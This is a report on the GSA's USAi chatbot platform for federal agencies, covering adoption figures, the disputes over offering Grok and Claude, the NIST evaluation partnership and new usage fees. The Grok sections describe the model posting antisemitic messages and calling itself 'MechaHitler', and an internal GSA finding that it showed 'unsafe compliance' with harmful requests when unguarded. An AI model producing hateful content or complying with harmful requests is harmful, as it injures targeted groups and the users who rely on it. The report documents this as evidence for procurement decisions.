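The GSA has given several counts of participating agencies. A spokesperson gave the first in late 2025, in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies*. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported the only count in a budget document, from April 2026.

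| Date | Agencies | How the GSA or the report put it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | More than 15 | "Actively partnering" to deploy USAi | FedScoop |
| December 2025 | More than 20 | USAi "rolled out" to them | FedTech |
| April 2026 | 15 | Using the service, with others on a waiting list | Nextgov/FCW |
| June 2026 | More than 25 | Already using the platform | MeriTalk |

The apparent fall between December and April may only reflect different definitions, since an agency with an environment but few active users could count as "rolled out" but not as using the service. The budget figure may also have been some months old when the GSA published it. The waiting list suggests that the GSA's capacity to set up USAi for new agencies limited growth more than lack of interest did, at least while the service was free.

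Reports conflict on how many agencies the GSA plans to add to USAi by the end of 2026. According to MeriTalk, Michael Lynch, the GSA's deputy administrator, said in June that it would add 60. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk for the same speech but gives the number as 16. One number may be a mishearing of the other. The lower one fits better with the first ten months, when the GSA signed up little more than 25 agencies.

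None of these reports gives the number of people using USAi across the government. An agency counts once whether ten or ten thousand of its employees use the chatbot, so the number of agencies is a poor measure of how much work USAi supports.

Whitman said in late 2025 that USAi had become "a code development across multiple agencies". He may have said "co-development", since he then described agencies learning from each other and telling the GSA what they needed, how they wanted to see their data and how they wanted to control use. He gave no example of a feature that another agency had built or requested. In February 2026 he said the GSA was in the early stages of forming a board of user agencies to give feedback.

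The GSA has also published favourable comments from users on a page showcasing the work of its technology fellows. One user, from a small agency, said that without the GSA "it would not be possible for us to have these kinds of capabilities", which supports the argument about shared procurement work. Another said that USAi made their work "leaner and quicker". The GSA chose the comments and did not name the people or agencies, so the comments don't show how typical these users were.

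Whitman was more cautious about results, saying in December 2025 that it was "too early to tell" what USAi's impact would be, partly because a government shutdown had followed soon after the launch. Asked in May 2026 about the return on giving everyone a chatbot, he said "fundamentally, we don't know", and that one purpose of USAi was to collect the data needed to find out.

### Evidence from outside the GSA

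FHFA's assessment is the strongest evidence from outside GSA because it describes specific tasks. It shows that at least one regulator was prepared to test USAi on confidential case files, a more serious use than drafting emails. However, its description of USAi's security probably relies on information from GSA, and the assessment contains no measurements of accuracy or time saved.

Outside commentators have mostly discussed what USAi might achieve. Stan Soloway, a consultant and former defence acquisition official, told Washington Technology at the launch that it would be "all to the good" if the GSA could make it easier to see where agencies were using AI. Massimiliano Claps, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told FedTech that agencies would benefit most if training and advice came with the tools.

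Neither the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, nor the GSA's inspector general appears to have published a review of USAi. In February 2026, Whitman announced a report on USAi's first six months, but it does not appear to be public.

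## Disputes over which models to offer, and the end of free access

When USAi opened in August 2025, it did not offer agencies Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The GSA had been considering Grok since at least June. Its staff met xAI representatives on 4 June, and a contract document on the website of the reseller Carahsoft carried the note "GSA Approved 6.26.25". xAI also announced that its products were on the Multiple Award Schedule, the GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, the GSA was testing Grok by July. That month, a public code repository that mentioned the tests became inaccessible after reporters asked about it.

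In the same month, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler" in some of them. xAI apologised and blamed a code update. By mid-August, Carahsoft no longer listed Grok among its federal products. Two of Wired's sources believed the posts were the reason xAI did not get an agreement like those the GSA had just signed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The GSA did not confirm this. A spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Zach Whitman said his staff still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to the agency's safety board. Both explanations may be right, because the posts gave the testers more to check.

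### The September 2025 agreement

On 25 September, the GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. xAI would provide engineers to help agencies set the models up, according to GSA (2025). The price undercut OpenAI's $1 a year. Some Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning groups objected that Grok produced inaccuracies, hate speech and ideological bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

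Before the agreement, the GSA's AI safety team and data scientists from the chief data officer's staff tried to reproduce the July behaviour, looked for its root cause, and tested for systematic bias. Based on the results, the chief data officer's office decided that Grok 4 met the safety team's guidelines. An unnamed GSA official gave this account in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Grok was still not available on USAi on the day of the announcement.

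A model could be sold through OneGov but not offered on USAi because a sale commits the GSA to much less. An agency that buys a product does its own security approval and decides what its staff may use it for. The GSA runs USAi itself, and employees of many agencies could start using a new model soon after the GSA added it. The xAI agreement also offered an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP's security requirements, which suggests that the 42-cent version did not meet them.

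### The internal report on Grok

*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published by The Wall Street Journal in late February, reported that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was kept off USAi, citing people familiar with the matter. A GSA team that studies AI had reported to senior officials that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". In the same period, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi. The site showed the logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

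"Unsafe compliance" means doing what a harmful request asks. An "unguarded configuration" is presumably one without a protective system prompt or filter, which is one of the conditions the GSA tests. If so, the report does not contradict the September decision, because Grok 4 could have met the guidelines when given sensible instructions and still complied with too many harmful requests without them. That weakness would matter particularly on USAi, because the GSA told programmers in November 2025 that the API had no safeguards beyond the model makers' own. An agency that connected its software to Grok would have had to add its own protections.

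Josh Gruenbaum, who headed the GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency evaluated all such models rigorously. He said that in this case it had "followed established procedures" and was determined to "keep it on schedule". He probably meant the Multiple Award Schedule, which his office managed. If so, he was defending the decision to sell Grok and did not address its absence from USAi.

The Wall Street Journal relied on unnamed sources for the reason Grok was missing from USAi, and the GSA has not published the report. Grok's absence alone would prove little, because OpenAI was a USAi supplier at launch, yet the November 2025 API documentation listed none of its models and the Journal found none on the site in February. But the GSA testers' worries were similar to those of other federal reviewers. The Journal reported that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024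 found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude. The Pentagon was still preparing to deploy Grok.

Grok has since joined USAi. In April 2026, Nextgov/FCW named xAI among the platform's suppliers, although a company's logo had previously appeared there before its models did. The GSA's API documentation is firmer evidence, and by late November it listed Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6.

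The GSA does not appear to have announced or explained the change. Improvements in newer versions cannot fully explain it, because Grok 4 is the model the agency tested in 2025. Microsoft's filter on API requests to Grok would reduce the problem described in the internal report, but the filter also covers OpenAI's models, so it probably comes with Microsoft's hosting rather than being a special condition for xAI.

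### Claude's removal and return

Anthropic's Claude models disappeared from USAi because of a dispute between the company and the Defense Department, which wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its technology. Anthropic's rules prohibited using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance, and the company refused to allow every lawful military use, according to the Journal. xAI had accepted those terms. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

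The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of endangering the military. Agencies already using it had six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. Its head, Edward Forst, said the agency rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security" and that secure AI required "alignment" and "trust". Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that Gruenbaum said the GSA had also ended Anthropic's OneGov agreement. Critics saw the order as punishment. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that it would discourage companies from speaking frankly to the government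 about how it should use their products.

On 26 March, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that paused the president's order. The GSA responded on 3 April with a short statement, in which GSA (2026) withdrew the February announcement and restored "the status quo in effect prior to February 27". It made three more specific commitments:

- The GSA would continue to allow "system integrations" with Anthropic's products.
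- It would offer Anthropic models in "GSA Chat" (GSAi).
- Anthropic models would also be available in "external facing services" and on the Multiple Award Schedule.

The GSA explicitly promised to return the models to GSAi, but its promise for USAi was indirect, because it named USAi only when describing the removal. "External facing services" almost certainly includes USAi, because the GSA runs that platform for other agencies, and withdrawing the February announcement would have had the same effect. The GSA did not give a date for the models' return or mention the OneGov agreement.

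Claude returned to USAi, and by late November 2026 Anthropic had as many models there as OpenAI. The OneGov agreement must also have resumed in some form, because Anthropic extended it in the autumn. FedScoop reported around the start of September that a judge had ruled the administration's ban unlawful. Anthropic's separate legal fight with the Pentagon continued in late October, but the GSA still signed a new agreement with the company that month.

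### Comparing the two exclusions

The GSA kept Grok off USAi for more than six months without saying that it had excluded it. Its staff had reportedly tested the model and found a specific weakness. The GSA removed Claude within a day and announced the decision publicly. According to the API documentation, the GSA may remove models "if they are found to not meet our standards". In its February statement, the GSA gave reasons that concerned the company's conduct and did not suggest that Claude had failed those standards.

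From late September 2025, agencies could buy Grok through the GSA's catalogue but could not yet test it on USAi, even though the GSA advised agencies to test models before buying them and the testers' most serious reported doubts were about Grok. The GSA withdrew Claude from both the catalogue and the platform.

Both testing and politics seem to have affected the decision on Grok. The instruction to display xAI's logo suggests that someone senior wanted Grok on the platform despite the report, but the staff who objected seem to have had enough influence to keep the model itself off, at least until late February. The testers' opinion made no difference to Claude's availability, since a presidential order removed it and a court order brought it back.

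Claude's removal was probably the more disruptive of the two for agencies. No agency had built anything on USAi that depended on Grok, but some may have connected software to Claude. Switching to another model is quick on USAi, but the GSA warns that models may respond differently to the same request, so a careful agency would have to test its software again.

### The partnership with NIST

On 19 March 2026, between Claude's removal and the injunction, the GSA announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

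CAISI agreed to supply the GSA with testing tools and advice on method. It would help the agency choose benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models), interpret the scores, and run hands-on tests in real federal work. A benchmark can show that one model answers more legal questions correctly than another, but an agency that receives thousands of public comments on a proposed rule needs to know whether the model summarises them accurately. The GSA's published account of its methods concentrated on general performance and harmful output, and largely left out tests on that kind of task.

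The two bodies also planned to write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. These could be the more useful part, because an agency using USAi's API has to judge for itself whether a model is safe for its purpose.

The announcement does not give CAISI a say in which models the GSA approves or commit either body to publishing scores. With CAISI's help, the GSA might have defended its doubts about Grok more firmly or shown that they were exaggerated, but better tests would not have kept Claude on the platform in February.

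### Fees without prices

The GSA had told agencies in April 2026 that USAi would not stay free. It said in its budget request that it planned to start charging in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. Congress had been paying for much of the platform through the Federal Citizen Services Fund. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that fees would let the GSA invest in security and meet growing demand "without relying solely on appropriated funding". TTS already charges for some of its other shared services. Some of TTS's work depends on a fund that is legally required to recover all its costs, which the agency has struggled to do.

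The change came a month early. On 1 September, the GSA updated its website to say that USAi cost a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to MeriTalk. "Passthrough" presumably means that the GSA charges each agency what the cloud companies charge for its use of the models. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA did not respond when asked for details.

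In mid-October, USAi's *Partnerships* page said that the free trial had ended and that rates were "currently being established". The GSA's price list for late November still gave the pricing formula without any figures, which the agency may not yet have decided. Whitman had said in May that the price would depend partly on the size of the support team agencies needed.

A fixed fee costs a small agency far more per employee than a large one. The figures below, invented for illustration, assume that every agency pays a platform fee of $100,000 a year and that the average employee uses $60 worth of tokens a year.

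| | Small agency | Large agency |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 20,000 |
| Platform fee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Usage costs | $12,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total per year | $112,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Cost per user | $560 | $65 |

In this example, the small agency pays more than eight times as much per user, and the fixed fee makes up nearly 90% of its bill. The GSA could avoid this by basing the fee on an agency's size, but its public description does not say whether it will.

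### OneGov moves to paying for use

The nearly free offers that had competed with USAi in 2025 were also changing. OpenAI's $1 offer ended on 30 September 2026. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies instead receive a 50 percent discount on tokens until the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments can also use the new offer. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. The GSA stressed that the agreement has no platform fee or minimum order.

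Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40 percent discount on tokens, also without a minimum, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). That offer lasts until January 2029. Other companies kept their flat prices for the time being. In late November, an agency could still buy Gemini for 47 cents until February 2027, and Grok for 42 cents or Perplexity's search product for 25 cents until March.

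(The list of OneGov suppliers now also includes a company called (US)AI, which has nothing to do with the GSA's platform. It is a small Maryland firm that sells an "Intelligent Computing Platform" and won its contract in October, according to Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.)

Paying for use is fairer to agencies whose staff rarely open a chatbot, but it makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which warned that vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens, and an analyst at Forrester, who pointed out that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. In the hypothetical large agency, if 400 of the 20,000 users began running coding agents at $500 a month each, they would add nearly $2.4 million a year to its $1.3 million bill. USAi's weekly spending limits for API users would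 help contain such costs.

### What the platform fee has to buy

An agency that wants only ChatGPT can now get it at half price without paying a platform fee, so USAi has to offer something worth the extra money. In a webinar on 27 October, Ryan Palmer argued that USAi saves agencies months of purchasing and approval work, but he did not directly address the fees. He added that long trials can be pointless because models improve so quickly that a better one may be out before the trial ends. He compared this with the government's move to cloud computing, which he said had stopped and started over decades, according to FedScoop.

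Palmer also said that the GSA was trying to pass on OneGov savings to USAi's customers. If customers received the full 50 percent discount on all usage, the hypothetical large agency's bill would fall by 46 percent, to $700,000. The small agency's bill would fall by only 5 percent, to $106,000, because the discount would not apply to the platform fee.

For the small agency, Palmer's argument about approval work matters much more. If one of its employees costs $150,000 a year, a $100,000 fee equals eight months of that person's time. USAi might well save that much work in the first year, especially if the agency would otherwise have to approve products from several companies. The agency would presumably have to pay the fee again each year, but USAi is less likely to save as much work in later years, because keeping an approval up to date usually takes less work than getting one.
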